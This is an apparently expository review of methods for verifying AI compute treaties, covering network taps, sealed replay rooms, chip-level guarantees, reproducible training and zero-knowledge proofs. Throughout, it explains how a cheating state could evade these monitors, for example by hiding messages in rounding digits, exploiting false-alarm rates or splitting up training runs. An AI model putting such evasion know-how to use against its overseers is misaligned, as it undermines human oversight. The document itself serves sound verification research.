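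3. **Storage.** The Prover keeps the underlying data and writes a manifest, which lists what each stretch of traffic contained.
4. **Challenge.** The Verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice through a one-way link. If 3,000 random samples all pass, it can be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.1 percent of the records are false.
5. **Replay.** The Prover enters the matching data into a sealed room inside its own data center. The room holds at least three small clusters, one each for the Prover, the Verifier and a third party. Each checks the data against the hashes, replays the job and screens it for violations.
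6. **Answer.** If all three clusters reach the same result, the room releases it in a form the parties agreed beforehand. After a clean check this may be just the list of challenged hashes. After a violation it could include the hashes of the suspicious data.

The tap could expose the Prover's data. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of a similar design, notes that the Verifier's hashing computer has to see every reply that leaves the building. Cankaya proposes controlling what the tap can send by passing the hashes through a repeater that belongs to the Prover. The repeater turns the light into an electrical signal and back again, which removes any message hidden in the wavelength, and it can also vary the timing. The Verifier gets a copy of the repeater's output, so it can check that the Prover changed none of the hashes.

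The clusters in the sealed room need fast chips, which are too complicated for anyone to secure fully, so each side pairs them with a small, simple computer of its own. The simple computer gives the fast chip the inputs of a job and compares the result with the output that the Prover claimed. A corrupted fast chip can still return a wrong answer, but it can't fake a match because it is never given the claimed output.

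All three clusters have to produce matching outputs, so the third party cannot decide a dispute between the other two. Any side can block a result by making its own cluster's output differ, but the mismatch starts an investigation.

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) would need much less equipment, but Cankaya doubts that governments would trust TEE manufacturers to resist foreign states or their own. Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed room.

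The design is more complete for inference than for training. A group of a few hundred chips can answer requests with little outside traffic, so one modest tap can record that traffic. A large training run spreads over many such groups, which exchange far more data than a tap can easily record. The Verifier would have to put the whole training cluster behind one boundary or sample the internal links at random. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until the checks on training are ready.

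### Guards, cameras and inspections

All of this assumes that the chips can't communicate except through the tapped link. To make sure of that, Cankaya relies on physical security:

| Level of trust | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Constant monitoring | People who enter or leave, and the devices they touch; the wiring of taps and sensors; the outer perimeter; radio and sound from the servers |
| Random inspections | Splitters and other parts without logic; sensors; seals; who made each device |
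| No trust, even after inspection | Chips that a side did not make itself; software that it neither wrote nor can verify mathematically |

The Verifier's sensors can raise an alarm but send no other information. If inspectors need to examine a splitter more closely than a microscope allows, they should be able to swap it out at once and take it to a laboratory. Since a rival could bribe or threaten guards and inspectors, Cankaya suggests teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another.

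The sealed room needs stricter protection than the servers. A Prover that secretly uses its servers has to get the results out, and useful results are often large, so the Verifier can tolerate a slow leak from the servers. In the sealed room, the Verifier's own programmable machines handle the Prover's secrets, and Cankaya warns that a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter. The room may need only three racks of equipment, which makes it easier to guard. But putting a room in every data center would create many places where something could go wrong, and sharing a few rooms would require the Prover to send confidential data out of its buildings.

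A host government would have to let a rival's inspectors and equipment into its most valuable data centers, and both sides would depend on people as well as hardware. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent, and to take weeks or months to install. Some of the parts are not ready to meet these targets. For instance, power-line filters that block hidden signals are made in small numbers, mostly by hand. Amodo is building a pilot with taps and replay on one rack of chips, which is still far from a guarded national fleet.

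### Replay that the Verifier can't look inside

If the Prover owns the replay cluster and keeps its program secret, the Verifier needs another way to rule out training. Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*. They argue that inference naturally splits into small, separate jobs but frontier training can't be split this way, so the Verifier can check the size of the jobs without knowing what they do.

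The Prover first commits to a frozen package of model weights and code. As in Plan A, it then divides its recorded traffic into pairs of an input xᵢ and an output yᵢ. The workload is compartmentalized if every pair meets three limits:

size(xᵢ) ≤ X,  size(yᵢ) ≤ Y,  computing needed to get yᵢ from xᵢ ≤ C

For each pair the Verifier draws, the replay cluster must produce the output within the limits, using only the input and the frozen package.

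An ordinary request passes easily because even a million-token prompt is only about 2 megabytes, at two bytes per token, and the reply depends only on the prompt and the frozen model. A training step also depends on every step before it. To reproduce the result of a run on a trillion tokens, the cluster would need all the data since the freeze, which is about 2 terabytes, or a million times the size of that prompt. It would also need about three million times the computing used to read the prompt, because training takes roughly three times as much per token.

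The Prover could divide the run into short jobs, but then each job would need the current training state as input. For a model with a trillion weights, that state might take up 10 terabytes, with 2 for the weights and 8 for two running averages of past gradients. This is five million times the size of the prompt, a gap that only extreme compression could close.

Reuter and colleagues argue that a data center couldn't pass their checks during a frontier training run, even with algorithms designed to evade them. Their claim depends on how small a useful training job can become, which is hard to determine for methods nobody has invented. A Prover that could replace the frozen package every day might carry its training progress over in each replacement, so the Verifier would need a rule about where new packages come from. The replay cluster must also start each job with nothing else in memory,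 or the training state could be stored there.

This form of replay suits a ban on large training runs. It can't confirm that a permitted run used the declared data, because such a run would break the limits by design. It also wouldn't show what an approved model was doing for its users.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* keeps the small compartments but drops the replay. Operators would divide the chips into pods and restrict each pod's outside traffic, much like the bandwidth limits that Scher and Thiergart examined. A router would also send each request to a random pod, making it harder to pass training work along a planned chain of pods. Nobody would have to inspect the traffic or repeat any work, so there would be less information to leak. But the Verifier would get no evidence about any particular job and would have to rely entirely on the limits.

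### Building the checks into new chips

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would build the monitoring into the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the basic design, in which each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, that monitors all instructions and data passing in and out.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes hardware that produces receipts for the jobs it runs, much like the workload certificates that Baker and colleagues describe. If the receipts account for all of a data center's capacity, a developer could use them to prove that it ran no training job above a FLOP limit. A laboratory that runs physics simulations could prove that its chips did no AI work in a given month. Neither would have to reveal its jobs. The receipts would cover everything the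 chip did, unlike the occasional snapshots in Shavit's proposal, so the Verifier would have much less need for replay.

But both sides would have to trust the guarantee processor. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes to earn that trust with a fully open-source design that could resist tampering even by states. An open design helps only if the factory followed it, and Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its published design as an unsolved problem. A scan might also miss the sabotage by impurities that Cankaya cites. A simple processor is easier to check than a whole AI chip, but Ansari points out that it creates a single point of failure. If a state learned how to forge the processor's receipts, every site that used the processor could be affected at once.

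FlexHEG could also enforce rules. The interim report envisages the parties agreeing on updates through a cryptographic procedure. Without such a safeguard, whoever controlled the updates could restrict another country's computing. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification tool that is also an enforcement tool, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each action.

Time is the more immediate problem. According to Ansari, nobody has published how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip, and there are no working prototypes of on-chip metering in general. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide enough deployment another four, for a total of five and a half to eight years. A treaty signed before then would need equipment that fits existing chips. Baker and colleagues think some versions of FlexHEG could be added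 to existing machines as an elaborate kind of network tap.

Ansari, like Shavit, would settle for hardware that shows signs if it has been tampered with, so inspectors would still have to check for those signs.

### Error or cheating?

Whoever owns the equipment, some checks will fail, and the parties will have to decide why. Cankaya distinguishes three cases:

- **The data are missing or don't match their hash.** The Prover has failed the challenge outright, because it had a duty to keep the data and could have checked them beforehand.
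- **The replay gives a different output.** The Prover may have run something else, declared the wrong settings, or had a technical fault.
- **The three clusters disagree.** The room releases no result, and the parties investigate the clusters.

A replay whose output differs from the declared one is the hardest case to judge. If a second replay matches the declared output, the fault was probably in the sealed room. If all three clusters keep producing the same mismatched output, the cause lies in the Prover's original run or its declaration. A stray bit flip during the original run would look the same as a false record. The Prover might be allowed to correct its declared settings and try again, but each attempt would also give a cheater another chance to find settings that reproduce the declared output.

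The method in Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) would keep the Prover from blaming a mismatch on rounding, a common excuse. If the Prover records its hardware and software setup along with each output, the replay should match exactly. The paper covers only inference.

Rare faults still add up when the Verifier checks many jobs. If it checks a million a day and faults cause mismatches in one honest job in 100,000, it will see about ten mismatches a day. A Prover that falsified one job in a million would add about one more, too few to notice in a single day's count. Over a year, honest faults would cause about 3,650 mismatches, give or take roughly 60, and the false jobs would add 365. The excess would be clear if the Verifier knew the honest rate. However, a Prover could inflate the Verifier's estimate of that rate by running unreliable hardware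 during the tests used to measure it.

A reader of Cankaya's draft on LessWrong raised a similar objection. The reader argued that deterrence works only if an alarm means cheating, so a Prover could keep its violations within the normal rate of false alarms and let the Verifier learn to ignore the alarms. This objection has little force when the alarm is triggered by a missing file, but it is strongest where AI "inspector agents" judge whether someone used a model for a forbidden purpose, since those judgments will often be wrong.

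Cankaya acknowledges the problem and warns that the Prover has less reason to obey if it can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, but that the agreement will soon collapse if the Verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. The parties would therefore have to test the system for typical false alarms and agree in advance on steps in which the Prover discloses more and more until the cause of an anomaly is clear. Cankaya doesn't specify these steps and regards them as partly a political question.

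The Prover needs protection from false alarms too. A dishonest cluster in the sealed room could report a wrong result to signal the Verifier. Cankaya counts this as one bit per fault. A fault could convey more if the Verifier can see which check failed, since picking one check out of a million conveys about 20 bits. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on a maximum fault rate, above which the Verifier's own equipment would come under suspicion.

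## Can a training run be repeated exactly enough to count as evidence?

A failed replay is evidence of cheating only if an honest run would have passed. Replays of honest runs often don't match the original exactly. This nondeterminism comes mainly from chips adding rounded numbers in different orders.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101. Chips usually keep more digits, but they still round, so the order of addition can still change the result. In an example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ comes to 0 from left to right, but to 0.1 if the computer does the subtraction first.

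A chip splits long sums among many small processors that work at once. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya distinguishes two reasons why the order of addition can change. Some programs let each processor add its share to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on chance timing, which a Verifier can't recreate. Other programs always use the same order under the same conditions. A different type of chip, software version or batch size can change that order, but a Verifier can recreate those conditions.

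Chance differences in timing are common in training, especially when the chip calculates gradients. *DASH* (2026) found differences of about 0.0001 in gradients between supposedly identical calculations. These differences grow because each update starts from the weights the last one produced. Slightly different weights give a slightly different gradient, which can push the weights further apart. If each update enlarged the difference by just 1 percent, 1,000 updates would multiply it by about 21,000.

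In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of Nvidia chip, using the same software, random seed and data order. They could repeat a run exactly on any one type of chip, but models trained on different types diverged steadily. Starting the replay from a declared checkpoint limits this divergence.

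### Accepting a margin or requiring an exact match

The simplest remedy is to accept any result within a margin of the declared one, as Nguyen and colleagues did in their tests. The Prover can then train as it normally does. But a false declaration also passes if its error is small enough, and Srivastava and colleagues cite several studies in which forgers exploited the margin in Proof-of-Learning. A Prover might also hide messages in the last digits of its results, or slip unreported work into a batch, and blame the difference on rounding. A margin is safer for checking coarse claims, since Suliman and colleagues found that replacing a whole batch of data causes errors much larger than the noise.

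If honest runs match exactly, the Verifier needs no margin of error and can compare hashes instead of weights. The Prover can also store less. It needs a hash of every checkpoint but only some of the checkpoints themselves, because it can recreate the others by repeating the training steps that led to them.

Cankaya proposes that the Prover record its setup for inference, including batch sizes and how it divided the model among chips. This record allows exact matches without slowing the original computation. The Verifier doesn't need the same chips, because Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates how several Nvidia chips round. In one test, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers in one part of a language model. The method fails where the order of addition depends on chance timing, so the Prover would have to replace the programs that work this way before training.

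### How a training network settles a dispute

Decentralized training networks already have to check work by people they don't trust. They pay strangers for the use of their chips, and a stranger might skip some of the training or tamper with the model. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, describe a method for settling disputes about such work, developed at the company Gensyn. The client gives the same job to at least two providers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee with little computing power, who may be the client, finds out who is wrong:

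1. Each provider sends hashes of the checkpoints it saved during training. The referee finds the first checkpoint on which they differ.
2. The providers repeat the stretch just before that checkpoint, hashing their progress at shorter intervals. They continue until the dispute is about a single training step, which both started from the same weights.
3. Each provider lists the operations in that step, such as matrix multiplications, with hashes of their inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first entry that differs.
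4. If the providers list different operations, the referee checks which one the client's program requires. If they list different inputs, the referee traces these back to earlier results on which both agreed. If only the outputs differ, the referee does the calculation itself.

Suppose a run has a million steps and each comparison uses 100 checkpoints. The first comparison narrows the dispute to 10,000 steps, the second to 100 and the third to one. The providers repeat 10,100 steps, or about 1 percent of the run, while the referee repeats at most one operation. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

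The method identifies the right result as long as at least one provider is honest. If all of them return the same false result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it.

An honest provider would also lose a dispute if its chip rounded differently from the referee's. To prevent this, Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library of reproducible operators. Each number in the product of two matrices is a separate sum. RepOps lets the chip work on many of these sums at once, but adds the terms within each sum in a fixed order. This gives identical results on different types of chip, but it is slow because the chip can't divide up the work as freely. The 2025 version worked only with 32-bit numbers and on one chip at a time, whereas large training runs use thousands of chips and often shorter number formats.

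Gensyn has since used the approach in products, but mainly to check finished models. *Introducing Judge* describes a service that uses Verde to evaluate models. In April 2026 the company launched Delphi, a prediction market where AI models decide the outcomes. Gensyn's Fielding says in The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* that anyone can repeat a model's reasoning on other hardware and get an identical result. These products are a working precedent for replaying inference, but not a large training run.

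### Logging the close calls

Srivastava and colleagues instead let each chip add in its own order. The trainer and the auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer of the network. Most differences between their results affect only the extra digits, so rounding removes them.

The exceptions are numbers close to halfway between two rounded values. If both sides were rounding to whole numbers, the trainer might get 2.5001 and round up to 3, while the auditor gets 2.4999 and rounds down to 2. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded each number near a halfway point, and the auditor rounds in the logged direction if its own number falls on the other side.

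The tests used ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and GPT-2, which has 117 million. The auditor's weights matched the trainer's exactly for every pairing of the three chip types when the auditor used the log, but still diverged without it. The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 numbers per step, out of tens or hundreds of millions of log entries.

The trainer can't predict which log entries the auditor will need, so it has to keep them all. For GPT-2, the compressed log took about 20 megabytes per 512-token step, or 2 terabytes for a run of 100,000 steps. The log grows with the amount of data, so a step with a million tokens would need about 40 gigabytes even for this small model.

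The log also gives a dishonest trainer a little freedom. A trainer that knows which chip the auditor has can choose which way to round values near a rounding boundary, then pick the resulting model it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant a backdoor of the trainer's choosing, because every candidate model still comes from the agreed data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

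### What exact repetition costs now

RepOps and the rounding log both make different types of chip produce the same results. If the replay cluster has the same chips, software and layout as the original, the Prover only has to make its program repeatable, which adds much less overhead. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) describes a cryptographic scheme that needs exact repetition, and reports how much this repeatability slowed the training of a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. Training took 1.6 percent longer with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9 percent longer with 4,096 and 8.2 percent longer with 8,192.

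Most of this delay came from calculating gradients for attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. Better programs may remove much of it. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports that the repeatable modes of two widely used attention programs take 19 and 24 percent longer than their normal modes. With the paper's own repeatable attention program, the time for a full training step of a 1-billion-weight Llama was within 0.5 percent of normal.

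| Task | Extra time | Conditions for an exact match | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ResNet-50 and fine-tuning GPT-2 with a rounding log | 20–40% for the trainer, 30–70% for the auditor | Three types of Nvidia chip | Srivastava and colleagues |
| Training a 1-billion-weight Llama with RepOps | 67% on an A100, 374% on an older T4 | Different chip types, one chip at a time | Arun and colleagues |
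| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight Llama with RepOps | 126% on an A100 | Different chip types, one chip at a time | Arun and colleagues |
| Training a 7-billion-weight Llama on eight H100s | 1.6–8.2% | Same setup | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
| Answering requests with models of 30 and 70 billion weights | 4–17% | Same request in different batches | Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent* |

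Making communication between chips repeatable may slow training more. In very large models, several chips often share each matrix multiplication and then add up their partial results. For messages above 128 megabytes within one server, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues could make this addition repeatable only with settings that lost 64 or 89 percent of the bandwidth. Training wouldn't slow down by that much, because chips spend only part of their time communicating and can often calculate meanwhile. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say the 64 percent loss could make each training step take 6 to 10 percent longer, but that the effect is probably small in practice. They haven't tested this on a full training run, and they propose a custom program that would avoid the bandwidth loss.

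Developers have their own reasons to want exact repetition. The Chinese company DeepSeek designed its training programs to be repeatable because this makes faults easier to find, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports "minimal performance overhead". This is the best sign so far that large training runs can be made exactly repeatable without slowing them much. However, a developer repeating its own run already has the right chips, software and records, which a Verifier would need to obtain.

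Reinforcement learning gives developers another reason to make training repeatable, because one program generates the model's answers and another trains on them, and rounding differences between the two can disrupt training. In September 2025, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported that making text generation repeatable slowed it by 34 percent, compared with 62 percent in an earlier version by Thinking Machines Lab. By November 2026, Xin and colleagues could make the two programs agree exactly while slowing text generation by only 3 percent. Their training run stayed stable, while the ordinary version collapsed.

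*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a way to get identical answers when a model runs on different numbers of chips. This could let a Verifier replay inference on a smaller cluster than the Prover used.

Repeatable training is not yet standard everywhere. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* lists it as a slower option that is off by default. A treaty would have to require repeatable training before a run begins, because nobody can remove the effects of random timing differences from a finished run.

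### Honest errors in an exact replay

Exact matching also makes hardware faults look like cheating. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite estimates that a chip silently corrupts a result about once every 10,000 to 100,000 hours. At that rate, a run of 10 million chip-hours would contain 100 to 1,000 such errors. If the errors fell at random among 1,000 segments and each changed the final weights, about 10 to 63 percent of the segments would fail an exact replay even if the Prover was honest.

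With 100,000 segments, the share would fall to between 0.1 and 1 percent. For the remaining failures, the two sides could use Verde's method of narrowing a dispute to trace each mismatch to one wrong operation. They could then insert the Prover's faulty result into the replay and check that everything afterwards matches. That would show that the fault was isolated, but not that it was accidental. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list the problem of telling deliberate changes from random faults as unsolved.

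### From paid strangers to rival states

Blockchain systems that settle disputes in this way usually require participants to put down a deposit, which they forfeit if they lose. If a provider could gain $1,000 by cheating and had a 10 percent chance of being caught, a deposit of more than $10,000 would make cheating unprofitable. Verde doesn't yet include deposits, and Arun and colleagues leave the design of incentives to later work.

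A deposit is unlikely to deter a state that expects a military advantage from a forbidden model. The state's main losses would be the collapse of the agreement and the other side's response, which are harder to predict than an automatic fine. A treaty might still borrow another rule from the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, in which a judge can penalize an auditor for a false alarm as well as a trainer for false training. This could discourage a Verifier from making accusations just to slow a rival down.

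Verde also relies on a second provider that does the whole job independently. Two providers using RepOps on A100s would need about 3.3 times the chip time of one ordinary run to train the 1-billion-weight Llama. Under a treaty, no independent party would have a second copy of a secret frontier run, so the Verifier would have to take the second provider's place and re-run only a few sampled segments.

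The need for secrecy is a further problem. Verde's referee has the model's structure, starting weights and training data, and Srivastava and colleagues note that a company with a secret model would have to trust the auditor with its weights. A treaty would need something like Cankaya's sealed room. Even the last disputed operation could reveal some weights or data, but it is small enough for a simple processor to check, and two rivals might find it easier to agree on such a processor than on a whole AI chip.

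A provider that cheats to save money has to cheat on a large part of the job, and it won't pay for an expensive forgery, though a state might. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, calls verifying training "arguably more technically demanding" than verifying inference.

A treaty could be easier to check in one respect, because it could require the replay cluster to use the same type of chip as the Prover, whereas a network has to accept whatever chips its providers own. But a Verifier that suspected those chips had been sabotaged would want to use its own, and would again need different types of chip to produce exactly the same results.

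Cankaya's imitation of Nvidia chips on ordinary processors might solve this if someone extended it to training, but it would be slow. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP split into 100,000 equal segments has 10²¹ FLOP in each. If the imitation is ten times slower than ordinary calculation, a single processor at the speed Cankaya assumes would take about 20 years to re-execute one segment. A thousand processors could finish it in about a week if they could divide the work efficiently.

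## Would cryptographic proofs or secure chips do the job better?

To replay a rival's secret training run, a Verifier needs either a machine that both sides trust or an elaborate way to do without one. Two other technologies might make this unnecessary. With a zero-knowledge proof, the Prover proves mathematically that it did a computation correctly, without revealing anything else about it. With a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the chip signs a statement of which program it ran. Neither can yet substitute for replay for large training runs under a treaty between rivals, and the most detailed plan for proving such a run includes replay as a step.

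| | Replay | Zero-knowledge proof | TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a successful check shows | The declared inputs give the declared results in the sampled parts | The committed inputs give the committed results | A chip with a valid key ran a particular program |
| What the Verifier has to trust | The replay cluster and its guards | The cryptography and the program that checks the proof | The manufacturer, and the chip's resistance to its owner |
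| What the Verifier learns | Possibly the model, data and code, unless the cluster is sealed off | Only that the claim is true | The program's hash and whatever the program reports |
| Cost | The original computing again for each sampled part | About 40 to 100 times ordinary computing for recent proofs of inference, and far more for training | Little more than the work itself |
| Readiness | Small experiments and a pilot | Prototypes for inference; for training, only small networks and fine-tuning | Available in current chips, but open to attack by a state that owns them |

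Like replay, proofs and signatures cover only the work the Prover submits, so the Verifier would still need to do compute accounting and search for hidden data centers.

### Why earlier proofs used an imitation of the computation

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and there is a quick way to check it. Suppose the Prover claims that C is the product of two matrices, A and B. The Verifier can choose a random list of numbers, r, and test whether:

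A(Br) = Cr

To check a claim that matrices A and B multiply to give C, the Verifier can multiply a random list of numbers by B and then by A, and compare the result with C times the same list. If C is false, the two results will almost certainly differ. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes much less work than multiplying two matrices. If A and B each have 10,000 rows and columns, the full product takes a trillion multiplications, while the test takes 300 million. Proof systems combine shortcuts like this with cryptography, so that the Verifier doesn't have to see the matrices.

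The test requires exact arithmetic. AI chips would round the two sides of the equation differently, so even a correct C could fail. Earlier proof systems therefore converted the model to fixed-point numbers (whole numbers with an assumed decimal point) and proved the calculation using those. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that such a proof covers a different computation from the one the chips performed.

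For inference, the provider can get around this by serving the whole-number version to its customers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes such a system. The conversion makes the model slightly worse. On one set of texts, the whole-number version of a model with 32 billion weights chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions.

Small errors matter more in training, because the imitation would produce slightly different weights after each step and the differences would grow. A developer could in principle do the entire run in whole numbers, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no frontier model whose main training run used only 8-bit whole numbers.

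The other obstacle is the amount of computing a proof requires. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate, reported by Baker and colleagues, that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the run itself. At that rate, the chips that finished a run in 30 days would need about 41,000 years to prove it. The Prover would also have to reveal the structure of its model, which many developers keep secret.

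Experiments on training have therefore been small. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image classifier. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove. Other work covers only fine-tuning. The proofs in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) apply to methods that change a small share of the weights, and they allow for rounding errors.

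### A proof about a step that the Prover repeats

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that these obstacles come from the way earlier systems worked and not from zero-knowledge proofs as such. Their June 2026 design checks samples of the real floating-point computation:

1. Before training, the Prover publishes a hash that covers its dataset, its starting weights and a private description of one training step. The description lists the network's operations, the number formats and the rule for ordering the data.
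2. The Verifier picks random examples from the committed dataset. The Prover carries out one training step on them and proves that it followed the description.
3. During the run, the chips hash six intermediate results in every layer of the network at every step, and the Prover publishes these fingerprints in a chain. Network taps separately hash the traffic between servers.
4. The Verifier signs the end of a stretch of the chain, after which the Prover can't alter it. Only then does the Verifier draw a random step, one of the results in that step, and some of the numbers in that result.
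5. The Prover loads the weights it stored for that step and re-runs the challenged operations on its own chips, which recovers the intermediate numbers.
6. A public checking program confirms that these numbers match the earlier fingerprints and the taps' records, and that the sampled numbers follow from their inputs under the chip's own rounding rules. The Verifier receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes that all the checks succeeded.

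The fifth step is a replay, which the design moves onto the Prover's machines, where the weights can stay. The proof prevents the Prover from lying about the outcome. Together, these remove the need for a replay cluster that both sides trust. Training still has to be exactly repeatable, or an honest Prover's numbers wouldn't match its own fingerprints. The Verifier also has to trust the taps, because without an outside record the Prover could publish a consistent set of fingerprints for a run that never took place.

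Storage limits how far back the Verifier can look. For a model with 405 billion weights, one copy of the weights is 810 gigabytes, so keeping copies from the last 100 steps requires 81 terabytes. To answer a challenge about an older step, the Prover would have to keep every copy or recreate the step from an ordinary checkpoint.

### Sampling within a step

Even one training step is too large to prove in full. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking one multiplication and addition takes about 90 elementary equations, so a full proof of one step of Llama 3.1 405B would need about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ equations. They reduce this to 2.6 × 10¹³, mainly by checking 4,605 random entries in most of the large matrix products.

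The chance of missing every false entry in a matrix would be about 10⁻²⁰ if 1 percent of the entries were false, but 63 percent if only 0.01 percent were. The cryptography guarantees that the sampled entries are correct, but the Verifier's confidence in the rest depends on how widely the Prover cheated, as it does with ordinary replay.

Proving a whole step in this sampled form would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost $14,000, while proving a single operation would cost about $12. For a run of 100,000 steps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest 10,000 challenges about single operations, several hundred about parts of a step, and ten about whole steps. Together these would cost about $326,000, or 0.33 percent of an assumed $100 million training budget.

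This mix is weak against brief tampering. If the Prover falsified ten steps, the ten whole-step challenges would have a 0.1 percent chance of including one of them. The 10,000 smaller challenges would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one, but each would check only one operation within its step.

Compute limits are much easier to check. Every proof can carry a running total of the FLOP used so far, and the Prover can't produce a valid proof once the total exceeds the limit. If the Prover secretly trained on twice the declared amount of data, half of its steps would use batches that aren't in the committed dataset. Opening seven random batches would expose this with 99 percent probability. If the Prover used only 10 percent extra data, the Verifier would have to open 49 batches to reach the same probability. The taps would also record more exchanges between servers if the Prover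 ran more steps than it declared. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

### How firm are the estimates?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, and that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. Most of the increase comes from making training repeatable, a cost they measured on a model with 7 billion weights. They have not yet tested their assumption about the speed of proving.

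The earlier estimate of 5 × 10⁵ times is for proving a whole run, while the range of 2 to 10 percent is for the new design, which proves only a small sample of one, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Much of the saving comes from accepting a statistical guarantee.

Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient calculation for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that chips use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest of their 13 open problems and say a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. Their first target is a network with just a million weights.

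The design also doesn't yet cover:

- mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token;
- reinforcement learning;
- training spread over several data centers;
- traffic between chips inside one server.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues regard these as additions to the design, not reasons to change it. But they say mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning are increasingly important for frontier AI, so a system that doesn't cover them would miss much of what a treaty needs to check. Ansari places cryptographic proof of training among the mechanisms that treaties need most and that are least mature.

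### Proofs of inference have advanced faster

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a reply. The provider first commits to the model's weights, and each reply can then come with a proof that those weights produced it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

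Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the commitment takes 39 minutes and then covers about 16 million requests. A single H100 proves about 110 tokens a second. Proving takes about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference across the tests, and 94 times at the heaviest load. An ordinary processor can check a proof in 17 seconds without the weights.

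Cryptographic proofs have rapidly become faster. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that FlashProve proves 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds, while the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours. Constantin adds that regulators could use FlashProve to check that a provider's chips are serving approved models, which is also the purpose of replay in the first phase of Plan A.

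FlashProve still proves less than a treaty would require. Solberg notes that it handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time and by default checks only one token, the model's top choice for the next token. It doesn't check the random sampling that models usually use to generate text. Anthropic's team proved the protocol secure in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the working code matches the protocol exactly.

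Solberg's own system, Sable, proves a whole reply, including the random choices, and takes 41 to 50 times as long as inference. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, because Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would expose a secret model. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

Inference is easier to prove than training. The weights don't change during inference, so one commitment to them covers millions of replies. The proof covers only the forward calculation, whereas a training step also includes the gradient and the update to the weights. Each reply is independent of the others, while a training step depends on all the steps before it. Liang and colleagues point out that proving a run in full takes more computation the longer the run is.

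Some cryptographic proofs avoid the heavy computing needed to prove a training run by proving what the finished model can do. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves the model's score on them. A proof took 131 seconds for the main operations of a model with 13 billion weights. This could help a Verifier test whether a secret model stays below a limit on its abilities, but the score would not show which data or how much computing went into the model.

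### Would sampling make slow proofs affordable?

A Verifier needs proofs only for the pieces of work it picks to check. Suppose proving one token takes a million times as much computing as producing it, and the Prover sets aside 0.1 percent of its computing for proofs. The Prover can then prove one token in a billion. If it produced three billion false tokens, the Verifier would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of them. At two bytes per token, those tokens could carry 6 gigabytes of hidden data, less than a hundredth of a one-terabyte gradient. For a rule that allows only inference, even a millionfold overhead might therefore be bearable.

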